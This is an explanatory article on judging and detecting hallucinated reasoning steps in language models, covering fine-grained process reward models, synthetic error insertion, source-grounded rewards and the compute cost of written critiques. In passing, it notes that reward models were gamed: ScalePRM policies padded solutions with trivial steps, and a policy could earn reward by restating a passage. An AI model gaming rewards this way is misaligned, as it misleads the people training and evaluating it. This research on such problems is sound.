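| Fabrication | It states something that nobody can verify | Atlantis has about 1.2 million inhabitants |

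Because a calculator can expose calculation errors, the paper groups them with factual errors. But a judge can also redo a calculation itself, so only factual errors and fabrications usually require outside knowledge.

### Inserting errors into sound solutions

Human labels for six types of fault would have been expensive, so the team used Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, to generate faulty steps. The team started from correct step-by-step solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. The model first checked whether a step contained what a given fault requires, such as a calculation for a calculation error, a real-world fact for a factual error, or a reference to an earlier step for a logical inconsistency. If the step qualified, the team gave the model the question, the correct steps up to that point, instructions for that type of fault and two demonstrations, and the model wrote a faulty version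 of the step.

The invented step "A week has 7 days, so it has 7 × 24 = 168 hours" contains a calculation, so the model could change 168 to 158. It also states a fact, so the model could write that a week has 8 days. To add a fabrication, the model could cite "Euler's Third Theorem", which the paper gives as an example of a nonexistent formula. Its instructions are to write subtle errors that fit the surrounding text.

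This produced 12,000 examples for each problem set, spread evenly over the six types. The team had sampled 800 problems from each set, so each solution was reused about 15 times. The team then trained six classifier judges, one for each type. One version of the judges used Longformer, a small model designed for long texts, and another used Llama 3 8B.

The system ranks whole solutions by adding up the logarithms of the six judges' scores for every step. The paper defines each score as the probability that the fault is present, but adding up those logarithms would favour faulty solutions. The paper's example gives a faulty step a low score, so in practice the score must be the probability that the fault is absent.

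The system favours short solutions unless sound steps usually score much closer to 1 than they do in Li and colleagues' example. They argue that a solution's length doesn't affect its total, because sound steps score close to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. But the steps they present as sound score between 0.83 and 0.95. If all six judges gave a sound step 0.9, it would lower the total by 0.63. Four such steps would lower it by nearly as much as the 2.66 lost when one judge scores a fault at 0.07.

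### Which faults the judges caught

The table gives F1 scores for detecting inserted errors in MATH solutions, calculated from the precision and recall in the paper. F1 balances precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors that the judge flags). The coarse judge learned only from right-or-wrong labels on a much smaller set of solutions. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 3 Haiku judged from a prompt alone.

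| Type of fault | FG-PRM | Coarse judge | ChatGPT | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Logical inconsistency | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Calculation error | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Factual inconsistency | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Fabrication | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

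The paper reports that FG-PRM did best on contextual, logical, instruction and calculation errors, while the larger prompted models did best on factual errors and fabrication. It attributes the larger models' advantage to their size and greater world knowledge.

The precision and recall figures support only part of this. FG-PRM and ChatGPT were about level on calculation errors. (The paper reports an F1 score of 0.398 for FG-PRM on this type, but F1 cannot be lower than both precision and recall, which were 0.413 and 0.546.) On factual errors, ChatGPT led FG-PRM by only one point, and Claude trailed it. The prompted models were far ahead only on fabrication.

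Even that lead may have little to do with knowledge. The instructions for inserting fabrications give examples such as an invented treaty and a survey by an invented sleep institute. Such claims look out of place in the solution to a mathematics problem, even to a reader who doesn't know whether the treaty or institute exists. The scores for factual errors are a better measure of the judges' knowledge, and none was above 0.44. About six in ten of FG-PRM's flags for factual errors were false alarms.

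FG-PRM also misses an error in the paper's example of a success. The problem asks for the surface area of a box whose edges are prime numbers and whose volume is 385. The edges are 5, 7 and 11, so the area is 2(35 + 77 + 55) = 334. Step 6 of the solution miscalculates 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70 and gets 338. Step 7 muddles the formula, but step 8 gives the correct answer of 334. FG-PRM flagged step 7 as a logical inconsistency, which the coarse judge missed. But FG-PRM gave the wrong multiplication in step 6 a score of 0.87, about the same as the sound steps.

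### Choosing among 64 solutions

Llama 3 70B wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the judge picked one. With judges built on Llama 3 8B, FG-PRM picked a correct solution for 93% of GSM8K problems and 58% of MATH problems. Self-consistency reached 88% and 48%. A single judge trained on the same 12,000 examples, but with labels that marked only whether each step was faulty, reached 90% and 54%.

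That comparison suggests that knowing the type of fault helps, but FG-PRM also uses six judges, while the system it was compared with uses one. When Li and colleagues trained a single Longformer judge to name the type of fault, it reached 90% and 54%, almost the same as one trained without the types. The advantage may therefore come more from combining six models than from the types. They suggest another explanation, that the single judge had too few training examples of each type and so predicted "no error" too often.

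Removing the factual judge, one of six, lowered the score by 3 points on each problem set. This is surprising, because false facts are uncommon in solutions to math problems. Either that judge also responds to other kinds of errors, or differences of this size are mostly noise. The test sets seem to have had only 100 problems each.

### Do inserted errors resemble natural ones?

To test the judges on natural errors, the team had ChatGPT solve MATH problems and five experts label the errors, collecting 50 solutions for each type. FG-PRM's F1 for contextual errors was 0.53, slightly higher than on inserted ones, so its training did carry over. But on this test, the paper names only contextual and logical errors as types where FG-PRM beat all the other judges. The prompted models were still slightly ahead on factual errors and fabrication, although ChatGPT was judging its own solutions.

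With 50 solutions per type, the smaller lead could be due to chance. But there is a reason to expect a real difference, and it matters most for factual errors. One of the instructions suggests writing that water boils at 110°C at sea level, and to insert that error, a model has to know that the right figure is 100°C. Inserted factual errors are therefore mostly about facts the inserting model knows. A model that states a false fact by accident often doesn't know the true one, and training on inserted errors gives a judge few examples of that kind.

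Later projects inserted errors on a larger scale. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, had a model rewrite sound steps into 73,829 wrong ones. To make the errors more realistic, its prompt had the model consider how the reasoning could "naturally deviate". *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) used symbolic rules to create 20,000 faulty examples, with errors such as confusing AND with OR or leaving out a prerequisite. A program can verify with certainty that such a step is wrong, but the mix of errors depends partly on the rule templates and may not match the mistakes that models make.

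*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on inserted errors did not teach models to correct themselves in multiplication and Sudoku, where a program can check every step. The models corrected an error only after writing that they had noticed one. Correcting one's own work is a different task from judging another model's, but both begin with recognizing the error.

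### Why writing cannot supply a missing fact

A critique comes from the same model as the score that follows it. Write *y* for the text under judgement, θ for the judge's parameters, *c* for the critique and F for the true state of affairs. For a judge without access to a source,

P(c | y, θ, F) = P(c | y, θ).

A critique can draw only on the text the judge is given and the judge's parameters. Writing it may help the judge recall facts it would not have used in a one-token verdict, but neither format can supply a date the judge never learned. This may be why critiques helped HaluSearch little on SimpleQA.

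A score-only judge that has learned the wrong year for the fall of the Berlin Wall would approve a step containing that year without giving a reason. A critique-based judge with the same false belief might write, "The Wall fell in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved." The Soviet Union did dissolve in 1991, and this true detail makes the false date more convincing. Critiques can also mislead by inventing faults, which can make a reader doubt a correct statement.

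In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested self-criticism on facts that models often don't know. They asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, about molecular formulas, crystal structures and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). When the models criticized and revised their answers without tools, the error rates for formulas and crystal structures changed by at most one percentage point. The error rate for formation energies rose from 31% to 38%, because the models made 55 correct answers wrong and corrected only 35 wrong ones.

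A more elaborate method didn't help much either. The models drafted an answer, wrote questions to check it, answered them separately and revised the draft. The error rate for formulas fell from 21.7% to 18.8%, and the other two error rates barely changed.

A judge with more knowledge than the model it judges can do better. Polat and colleagues also had a leading reasoning model judge the answers without a database. It flagged 71% of the wrong formulas, and 86% of its flags were right. So for factual errors, the judge's knowledge probably matters more than whether it writes a critique.

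### Checking sentences against a supplied text

The alternative is to give the judge a source, though the judge may ignore it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave language model judges reference answers that conflicted with what the models had learned, and the judges often failed to follow the references. The study created these conflicts by replacing correct references with wrong ones, so such direct conflicts are probably less common in practice.

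In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) supervised small reasoning models using questions paired with passages that contained the evidence needed to answer them. Before this training, they tested a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The passage supported the model's answer in 67% of cases, but it supported every sentence of the reasoning in only 6%. Many of the unsupported sentences were unimportant. The passage supported all the sentences that mattered most for the answer in 39% of cases.

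Unsupported reasoning behind a correct answer could still do harm. The team had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the unsupported statements, and the small model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. That rate is somewhat inflated because the team generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors.

Their training method, FaithRL, uses HHEM-2.1, a classifier from the company Vectara that decides whether a text supports a sentence. The reward works as follows:

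- If the final answer is wrong, all of the reasoning gets −1.
- If the answer is right, each sentence gets +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not.
- A supported sentence that nearly repeats an earlier one loses 0.2. If more sentences repeat the same one, the penalty grows by 0.2 each time, until the reward reaches zero.

A separate penalty discourages repeated phrases. Without such rules, the policy could earn rewards by restating the passage, much as the ScalePRM policies padded their solutions with trivial steps.

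When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, FaithRL also keeps only the sentences before it and has the policy write a new continuation. Training then compares the two versions. If the original earns −1 and the new version earns +1, the shared opening gets an average of 0, so the training signal falls on the sentences that differ.

The table gives averages over five sets of questions. The answer score measures how closely the words of the answer match the reference.

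| Training | DeepSeek, 1.5B: supported answers | DeepSeek, 1.5B: answer score | Qwen3, 1.7B: supported answers | Qwen3, 1.7B: answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| Reward for right answers only | 77.3 | 38.7 | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |

The reasoning improved too, with the share of unsupported sentences among the DeepSeek model's correct answers on NewsQA falling from 21.0% to 7.5%. A different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the sentences, so this measurement doesn't rely on the classifier that supplied the rewards. When the team rewarded only correct answers, unsupported reasoning became more common during training even as the answers became better supported.

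Most of the gain seems to come from generating new continuations from the right place. Without them, the DeepSeek model's share of supported answers was 67.2%, only one point higher than before training, although the model still received a reward for every sentence. Its answer score did rise, to 54.3. Nie and colleagues did not test a critique-based judge, so the study doesn't show whether writing an assessment would help a judge that is given the passage.

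### Supported is not the same as true

The model card for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* gives an example of a true sentence that the classifier should flag because it contradicts the supplied text. The text says that the capital of France is Berlin, and the sentence says that it is Paris.

If the answer key followed the text, FaithRL's reward would give "Paris" −1 here and "Berlin" +1. That is reasonable when a user wants to know what a document says. But if the training passages contain errors, the policy learns to repeat them. FaithRL's results show that its models stay closer to their sources, which makes them more truthful only when the sources are right.

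### Checking facts against a knowledge base

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checks the reasoning against a general knowledge base instead of a supplied passage. GPT-4o-mini splits the policy's reasoning into single facts, and a search finds the most relevant entries to check them against. The factual reward is the share of facts that the entries support. The policy also gets 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, and it gains or loses 1 point for its format.

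A policy that guesses correctly with probability *p* averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points for its answer. Declining earns 1 point, so guessing scores higher on average only if *p* is above two-thirds. The factual reward can shift this threshold, but a model that would get few answers right should usually decline.

The policies learned to decline more questions. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, training with KnowRL reduced a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers from 78.00% to 57.67% and raised the share it declined to answer from 20.33% to 40.67%. Declining instead of answering wrongly is useful, but KnowRL didn't teach the model more of the answers, since it got five questions right both before and after training.

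Most of this improvement evidently came from the reward for declining to answer, and checking the facts contributed little. When Ren and colleagues removed the factual reward and kept the rest, 60.67% of answers on SimpleQA were wrong, three points more than with the full reward. On a Chinese version of the test, 41.00% were wrong without the factual reward and 58.33% with it, because the model declined more often without it. When they instead kept the factual reward but penalized declining, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose to 78.67%.

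The factual reward also doesn't rule out lucky guesses. A right answer in the proper format earns 3 points even if none of the facts in its reasoning is supported, the same reward as for declining to answer after reasoning in which every fact is supported.

### Finding the error is the hard part

In the chemistry study, the checker that uses reference databases is an ordinary program. It extracts claims from a model's answer, compares them with the databases and looks for violations of physical law. If a claim fails the check, the program gives the model the correct value and has it answer again. This cut the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4%. The models needed the most help with obscure compounds. Before correction, they got 58% of the formulas wrong for the most recently recorded compounds and none wrong for well-known ones.

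Polat and colleagues work out how much each stage contributes. Let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong at first, *d* the share of those that the program detects, and *r* the share of detected errors that the model then repairs. Let *f* be the share of correct claims that the program flags by mistake, and *b* the share of those that the model then spoils. The error rate after correction is

e(1 − d·r) + (1 − e)·f·b.

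For molecular formulas, *e* was 0.22, *d* was 0.82 and *r* was 0.97. If false alarms do negligible harm, this gives 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) ≈ 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

Repair worked 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the kind of claim, but detection rates ranged from 19% to 94%. Detection was at the low end for formation energies, and their error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong and did not improve, because the program detected none of the 57 errors that it could have corrected.

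Some of the failures came from formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the program detected almost none of these errors because it could not read the subscript characters in formulas such as C₉H₈O₄. A language model judge would probably have no trouble with subscripts, which is one advantage of judges over programs.

The table compares the program with the reasoning model that judged without a database. Both assessed the same stored answers. The program detected fewer errors in the live correction loop. A space group describes the symmetry of a crystal.

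| Claim | Program: precision | Program: recall | Model judge: precision | Model judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Formation energy | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Space group | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The program caught more of the wrong formulas and space groups but raised more false alarms, while the judge caught more of the wrong formation energies. Only the program could supply the correct value, which proved important in another experiment. The team added a second detector that flagged a formation energy if the model gave different values when asked repeatedly. Where the program could read the values, detection rose from 19% to about 95%, but the error rate did not fall. The detector also flagged most of the correct values, and when the model tried again without a reference value, only 46% of the flagged answers were right.

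Checking against a database can also flag correct answers as wrong. For the band gap, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity, the reference database held computed values, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts lower than measured ones. A simple comparison flagged 116 of the models' answers as wrong, but 107 of them were correct measured values. Once the team accepted either kind of value, no errors remained.

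Correcting facts alone also didn't make the final answers more accurate. The team set 52 tasks that depended on a checkable fact, such as working out a compound's molar mass from its formula. Correcting only the facts left accuracy at 80%, compared with 83% without any correction, because the final answer also depended on arithmetic that the program didn't check. When the program also checked the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%.

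## The computing cost of written critiques

HaluSearch's judge may have to score 1,000 answers to a single question, so the price of one judgement matters. A common estimate of the work a language model does is

2 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations, since each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) applies this estimate to the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes.

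Suppose the judge has 8 billion parameters and reads a 300-token prompt containing the instructions, question and answer. Returning only a score takes 2 × 8 billion × 300 = 4.8 trillion operations, ignoring the one token of the score. If the judge also writes a 150-token critique, it processes 450 tokens, which takes 7.2 trillion operations. For 1,000 answers, the totals are 4.8 quadrillion operations without critiques and 7.2 quadrillion with them.

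The ratio of 1.5 depends on how much the judge has to read. The scoring instructions are the same in every call, so software can process them once and reuse the result. If these instructions make up 200 of the 300 tokens, the two calls drop to 1.6 and 4.0 trillion operations, and the critique-based call takes 2.5 times as much computation.

### Why the delay grows faster than the computing

A critique adds much more to the waiting time than to the number of operations. A model can read all 300 input tokens in parallel, but it has to write a critique one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip must fetch all the model's parameters from memory. This judge's parameters take up 16 billion bytes, at two bytes each.

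NVIDIA's H100 chip performs roughly 500 trillion operations and reads roughly 3.2 trillion bytes from memory each second. At those rates, it takes about 10 milliseconds to read the input and 5 milliseconds to write each token, so the critique takes 750 milliseconds. The critique-based call therefore takes about 76 times as long as a call without a critique, although it uses only 1.5 times as many operations.

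Judging many answers together narrows the gap, because each pass over the parameters can then add a token to every critique. A HaluSearch round produces 50 completed answers. On the same assumptions, reading them all takes about half a second and writing the 50 critiques in parallel takes another three-quarters of a second, so judging with critiques takes about 2.6 times as long as judging without them. The rounds must run one after another, so critiques would add about 15 seconds to a 20-round search.

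### Critiques or more answers

The computing used for written critiques could instead generate more solutions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared these two uses of a fixed computing budget. It tested having one model write solutions and then judge them with written critiques against self-consistency, which uses all the computing to generate solutions.

Write S for the number of solutions, V for the number of critiques per solution, and λ for the length of a critique relative to a solution. The cost, measured in solutions, is

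C = S(1 + λV).

The trained judges could write critiques up to twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. Generating eight solutions with 32 critiques each therefore takes as much compute as sampling 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520 solutions for self-consistency. This slightly understates the compute critiques use, because the formula counts only the tokens the model writes and the judge also has to read every solution.

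Singhi and colleagues' main experiment used 128 MATH problems and a Llama 3.1 judge trained on GPT-4o's critiques, much as GenRM was trained on Gemini's. When they left out the compute used for judging, the judge with 32 critiques per solution matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. At equal compute, self-consistency did better over most of the practical range, and the judge needed eight times as much compute to match it.

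The table shows results for other models and tests, and gives computing as a multiple of the amount self-consistency used. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama and QwQ-32B were prompted to act as judges, without special training.

| Model and test | Computing to match self-consistency | Gain at a larger budget | Computing for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
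| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

According to the abstract, matching self-consistency takes "up to 8×" the compute, but two of the other experiments needed 16 and 64 times as much. The gains at the top end are also small. A gain of 3.8% on 128 problems is at most five problems, and a gain of 2.5% on the 64 GPQA questions is fewer than two questions.

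Critique-based judging outperforms majority voting (self-consistency) at large compute budgets because voting stops improving. For Llama on MATH, voting levelled off at around 128 solutions. Beyond that, more solutions don't change the most common answer, but a judge can still pick out a correct answer that few solutions reached. This helps most on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. On the hardest of the five MATH levels, the critique-based judge's relative improvement over voting reached 30%.

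Singhi and colleagues measured accuracy for many combinations of S and V and identified the best combination at each compute budget C. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and write about 2.5 times as many critiques of each. The best number of solutions also grew faster than the best number of critiques per solution for the other two models they tested.

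Poor critiques account for part of the computing the judges use. In most cases the judges needed at least 32 critiques per solution to do well, which suggests that a single critique was unreliable. The trained Llama judge matched the same model without training while using up to 16 times less computing. A judge whose first critique was usually right would need even less.

Self-consistency also can't always be used, because it requires short final answers that a program can match. It doesn't identify which step of a solution is wrong, so these results are relevant to choosing an answer but don't show whether a critique is the way to find a hallucinated step that takes the least compute.

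### Paying for more answers only when needed

A critique can save computing if the system uses it to decide when to stop generating answers. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that reads two answers together, reasons about them and rates each from 0 to 10. The policy model begins with two answers and writes more only if the judge rejects both. If a critique is as long as an answer and the judge accepts one of the first two, the system generates the equivalent of three answers, compared with eight for a vote among eight answers.

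The method depends on trustworthy ratings, so the training reward penalizes confident mistakes. The penalty is 2.30 points for rating a wrong answer 10, and 0.69 for a neutral 5. Before training, the judge gave high ratings to almost everything. Afterwards it was much better at recognizing pairs in which both answers were wrong, where voting cannot select a right answer.

Garg and colleagues report that this system matched self-consistency when both could use many answers, and beat it when they could use only a few, with one to three times fewer tokens. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the answers to AIME 2025, the system reached 77% accuracy with 75% as many tokens as self-consistency. The saving in computing was probably larger, because each of the judge's tokens takes a quarter as much computing as one from the larger model.

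This is consistent with the fixed-budget results, because the two systems use compute differently. Singhi and colleagues generated critiques of every solution, while Garg and colleagues used critiques to avoid generating more solutions. Much of the reduction in compute may come from stopping early, which self-consistency could also do, for example when the first four answers agree. Garg and colleagues compared their system with self-consistency using a fixed number of votes, so their result doesn't separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of stopping early.

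Judging answers in pairs may also have helped. In *V₁* (2026), models that compared their own answers in pairs chose better than models that checked one answer at a time with the same number of calls. But a call that covers two answers has a longer input, so the two methods did not necessarily use the same amount of computing.

### Checking every step of a proof

Step-by-step checking can take far more computation than these estimates suggest. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, each justified by a citation, a calculation or a fact from the question. Language model judges check the steps in parallel. If they object, the system can attempt a repair, and it finally either certifies the answer or declines to give one.

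On 100 GPQA questions, the system wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per question, while one ordinary attempt at a solution took 5,284. The system therefore wrote about as many tokens as eight ordinary attempts. Gupta and colleagues compared it with a strict form of self-consistency that gives an answer only if all eight attempts agree.

Both methods answered 35% of the time. The proof-checking system ran three times on every question and certified 105 answers, of which 92 (87.6%) were right. The vote gave 35 answers, of which 29 (82.9%) were right. The vote would have been more accurate than the proof-checking system if two more of its answers had been right.

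The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more precise. The 105 certified answers come from only 47 different questions, and repeated runs on one question provide less information than new questions would. Gupta and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole questions with all their runs. If the true difference is 4.8 points, a similar test would need nearly 800 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

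Whether the budget should include the tokens a system reads is debatable. The proof-checking system also read 71,628 tokens per question, compared with 795 for a single attempt. Counting those tokens raises the number of attempts that fit the same budget from eight to 19. With 19 attempts, a unanimous vote answered 28% of questions with 82.1% precision.

How blank responses are counted makes an even larger difference. With 30 attempts and blanks ignored, a unanimous vote answered 41 questions and got 38 right, a precision of 92.7%, using 1.57 times as many tokens in total as the proof-checking system. When blanks counted as disagreement, 30 attempts gave only 82.9% precision at the same 35% coverage as before.

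Judging probably accounts for only part of the 44,761 tokens. In a diagnostic run with a different configuration, 88 of 100 questions ran to completion, and 67 of those never reached a judge. In most of those 67, the system had failed to turn the answer into a valid chain of steps. The high token count is therefore stronger evidence against this way of preparing answers for judging than against critiques themselves.

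Unlike a vote, the system produces a chain of reasoning that a person can inspect. But when outside language models read the 105 certified chains without the answer key, they accepted only 61% to 68%, depending on how Gupta and colleagues combined their verdicts. A certified chain is therefore not a reliable proof, although some rejections may be mistakes because the outside models saw shortened versions of the chains.

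### A small classifier and a vote

A classifier judge generates no text, so it adds almost no delay. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier judge with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with Heimdall, a critique-based judge with 32 billion. Another 32-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The table shows the compute used for 32 solutions to one problem on a single H100.

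| Task | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 20 quadrillion | 1,434 seconds |
| Classifier judge | 0.41 quadrillion | 1.66 seconds |
| Heimdall, one critique per solution | 31 quadrillion | – |
| Heimdall, two critiques per solution | – | 3,424 seconds |

Even with one critique per solution, Heimdall needed about 76 times as many operations as the classifier. It also has about 21 times as many parameters, which leaves a factor of roughly 3.6 for everything else, including writing the critique. Heimdall took more than 2,000 times as long as the classifier because it had to write 64 long critiques token by token.

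When the classifier alone picked the best of 32 solutions to AIME 2025 problems, 60.8% of its choices were right, compared with 66.6% for a plain vote. Montgomery and colleagues got better results by combining its scores with the vote. They added up the scores of all solutions that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total, which raised accuracy to 68.8%. A variant that penalized answers that few solutions gave reached 69.1%.

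Suppose six solutions to the Berlin Wall question give these invented scores, where higher is better:

| Answer | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 22 years | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 20 years | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 18 years | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The answer 22 wins a plain vote, and 18 has the highest single score. The right answer, 20, has the highest total because a high total requires both good scores and some agreement.

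At equal compute budgets, the classifier and vote together beat Heimdall up to 22 quadrillion operations, or 22.5 minutes per problem. At 13.8 minutes, they led by 15.3%. With larger budgets, extra solutions helped less and Heimdall moved ahead, as Singhi and colleagues also found. These thresholds apply to these two judges and this test. The experiment shows that a small judge can perform well for the compute it uses, but it doesn't isolate how much compute a critique adds, because the judges differ in size and training. A score-only judge of the classifier's size would use about the same amount of compute as the classifier.

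### Judging less often than every step

A judge does not have to stop the policy model after every step. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied how many steps the policy model wrote between judgements. They had noticed that a classifier's score often barely changes from one step to the next. Across two steps, more than half of the changes were below 1% of the score's range.

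With a strong policy model, judging every second to fourth step worked best at medium and large computing budgets. On MATH, judging every third step reached about 88% accuracy, while judging every step took four times as much computing to reach 87.5%. A weaker Llama model did best on MATH when the judge checked every step, presumably because that model made mistakes more often.

Harder MATH problems also needed more frequent judging. AIME problems are harder still, but less frequent judging tended to work better on them at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems benefit from a wider search, or that the judge's scores for single steps were less useful on them.

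They then tuned the interval on separate problems, according to difficulty and budget. With 64 samples per question, this raised accuracy on MATH from 87.0% to 90.1% and roughly halved the computation. A setting that prioritized reducing computation used 54% less and still reached 88.6%. Most of the reduction came from the policy model writing fewer continuations. The formula used to estimate computation treats each call to the judge as if it processed a single token, so it includes little of the reduction in judging.

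That saving would be much larger for a critique-based judge. For a 12-step solution with 150-token critiques, judging every step takes 1,800 tokens, while judging every third step takes 600. But each verdict then covers three steps, so the critique has to identify the faulty one to locate a hallucination. Chen and colleagues tested only classifiers, and it is still an open question whether one critique of three steps is as accurate as three separate critiques.

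Choosing which steps to judge also helps. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), a search on MATH problems reached 45.0% accuracy with 64 calls per problem when the judge scored every intermediate state. When filters selected which states to judge, it reached 51.8% with 54 calls.

### Quick checks first, slow ones when needed

FlexiVe, a 14-billion-parameter judge introduced in *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025), varies the length of the critique instead. It has a slow mode with a long reasoning phase and a fast mode that skips it. In early tests, skipping that phase shortened a judge's output by a factor of 27 to 40 but caused many false alarms, so the team trained the fast mode with reinforcement learning.

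FlexiVe first runs several fast checks of the whole solution, each of which identifies the first wrong step or reports none. If enough of them agree, it accepts their answer. Otherwise it runs one slow check for every eight fast ones, so 32 fast checks would be followed by four slow ones.

The two-stage method saves tokens only if the fast checks agree often enough. If a slow check is 30 times as long as a fast one, four slow checks use as many tokens as 120 fast ones. The two-stage method uses the equivalent of 32 fast checks on every solution, plus another 120 when the fast checks disagree. It therefore uses fewer tokens than running four slow checks every time only if fewer than about 73% of solutions need the second stage.

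On ProcessBench, increasing the number of initial fast checks from 32 to 128 raised FlexiVe's score from 79.7 to 80.8. Using the slow mode 64 times for every solution gave 86.3, so the method that uses less computing loses some accuracy. GenPRM's 32-billion-parameter version scored 79.3 with eight critiques and no code, and 82.6 with code. In the 2026 conference version, Zhong and colleagues report that FlexiVe outperforms that GenPRM model with about 2.3 times less computing.

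Zhong and colleagues also found a way to offset the computation used for critiques, by stopping the policy model from rechecking a finished solution. When the policy model writes a phrase such as "let me double check", their system prompts it to assess whether the solution is already complete. If so, the system stops it and has FlexiVe check the work instead. If FlexiVe finds an error, the policy model gets one chance to revise.

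On a set of Chinese olympiad problems, stopping early without a judge cut token use to 43% of the original, but accuracy fell from 55.5% to 44.4%. With eight initial checks by FlexiVe, accuracy returned to 55.5% and the system used 80% of the original tokens. On AIME 2024, the same setting raised accuracy from 56.6% to 73.3% with 96% of the tokens. That gain is five questions out of 30, so its size is uncertain.

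### The one-off cost of training critiques

Critique-based judges also need critiques to learn from. For their main experiment, Singhi and colleagues had a model write four solutions to each of 7,500 problems, and GPT-4o then wrote four critiques of each solution. They discarded the critiques with a wrong verdict from the resulting 120,000. Zhao and colleagues filtered out about half of GenPRM's examples, and ScalePRM's labels took 16 checks per solution.

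Running a heavily used judge soon takes much more computing than writing its training critiques did. If the 38,000 critiques that Cheng and colleagues used for HaluSearch also averaged 150 tokens, GPT-4 wrote 5.7 million tokens for the final training set. The judge writes 150,000 tokens in a full search with 1,000 critiques, so it would write as many tokens after 38 questions. Even if each GPT-4 token took 100 times as much computing as one of the judge's, the totals would be equal after 3,800 questions.

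Reinforcement learning can train a judge without critiques from a stronger model. FlexiVe learned from 1,526 examples labeled only with the location of the first error, and Garg and colleagues needed only labels of right and wrong answers. The computation shifts to training, where the judge writes many critiques of its own for each example, 14 for FlexiVe and 16 in the first stage for the explanatory judge.

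### When a critique is worth its tokens

A 150-token critique uses as many generated tokens as two 75-token answers. It is worth generating if it improves the final choice more than two additional answers would, and more than a direct score from the same judge would.

When answers are short enough to compare, it makes sense to sample more of them until the vote stops changing, and to add a direct score, which takes little compute. A critique becomes worth considering when more samples no longer change the vote, when answers are too varied to count, or when the policy model will use the critique to repair a step. Even then, the step should contain something that the judge can work out or compare with a text. If the doubt concerns a date that the judge can't recall, looking it up is a better use of tokens.

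The judge can then reserve critiques for steps on which its direct scores are uncertain or its quick checks disagree. If it reads every step and critiques a share *p* of them, reusing the input it has already processed, the average cost in the opening example is

4.8 + 2.4p trillion operations.

If the judge writes critiques for one step in five, the figure is about 5.3 trillion, and the average time per call falls from 760 to 160 milliseconds.

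A small trial can show whether the critiques help enough to justify the extra computing. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy among accepted answers, predicted how much a system improved when it kept sampling until the judge accepted an answer. One round of judgements on answers with known labels is enough to estimate it. Running that round once with direct verdicts and once with critiques shows how much the critiques add, which can then be compared with the gain from using the same number of tokens to generate more answers.
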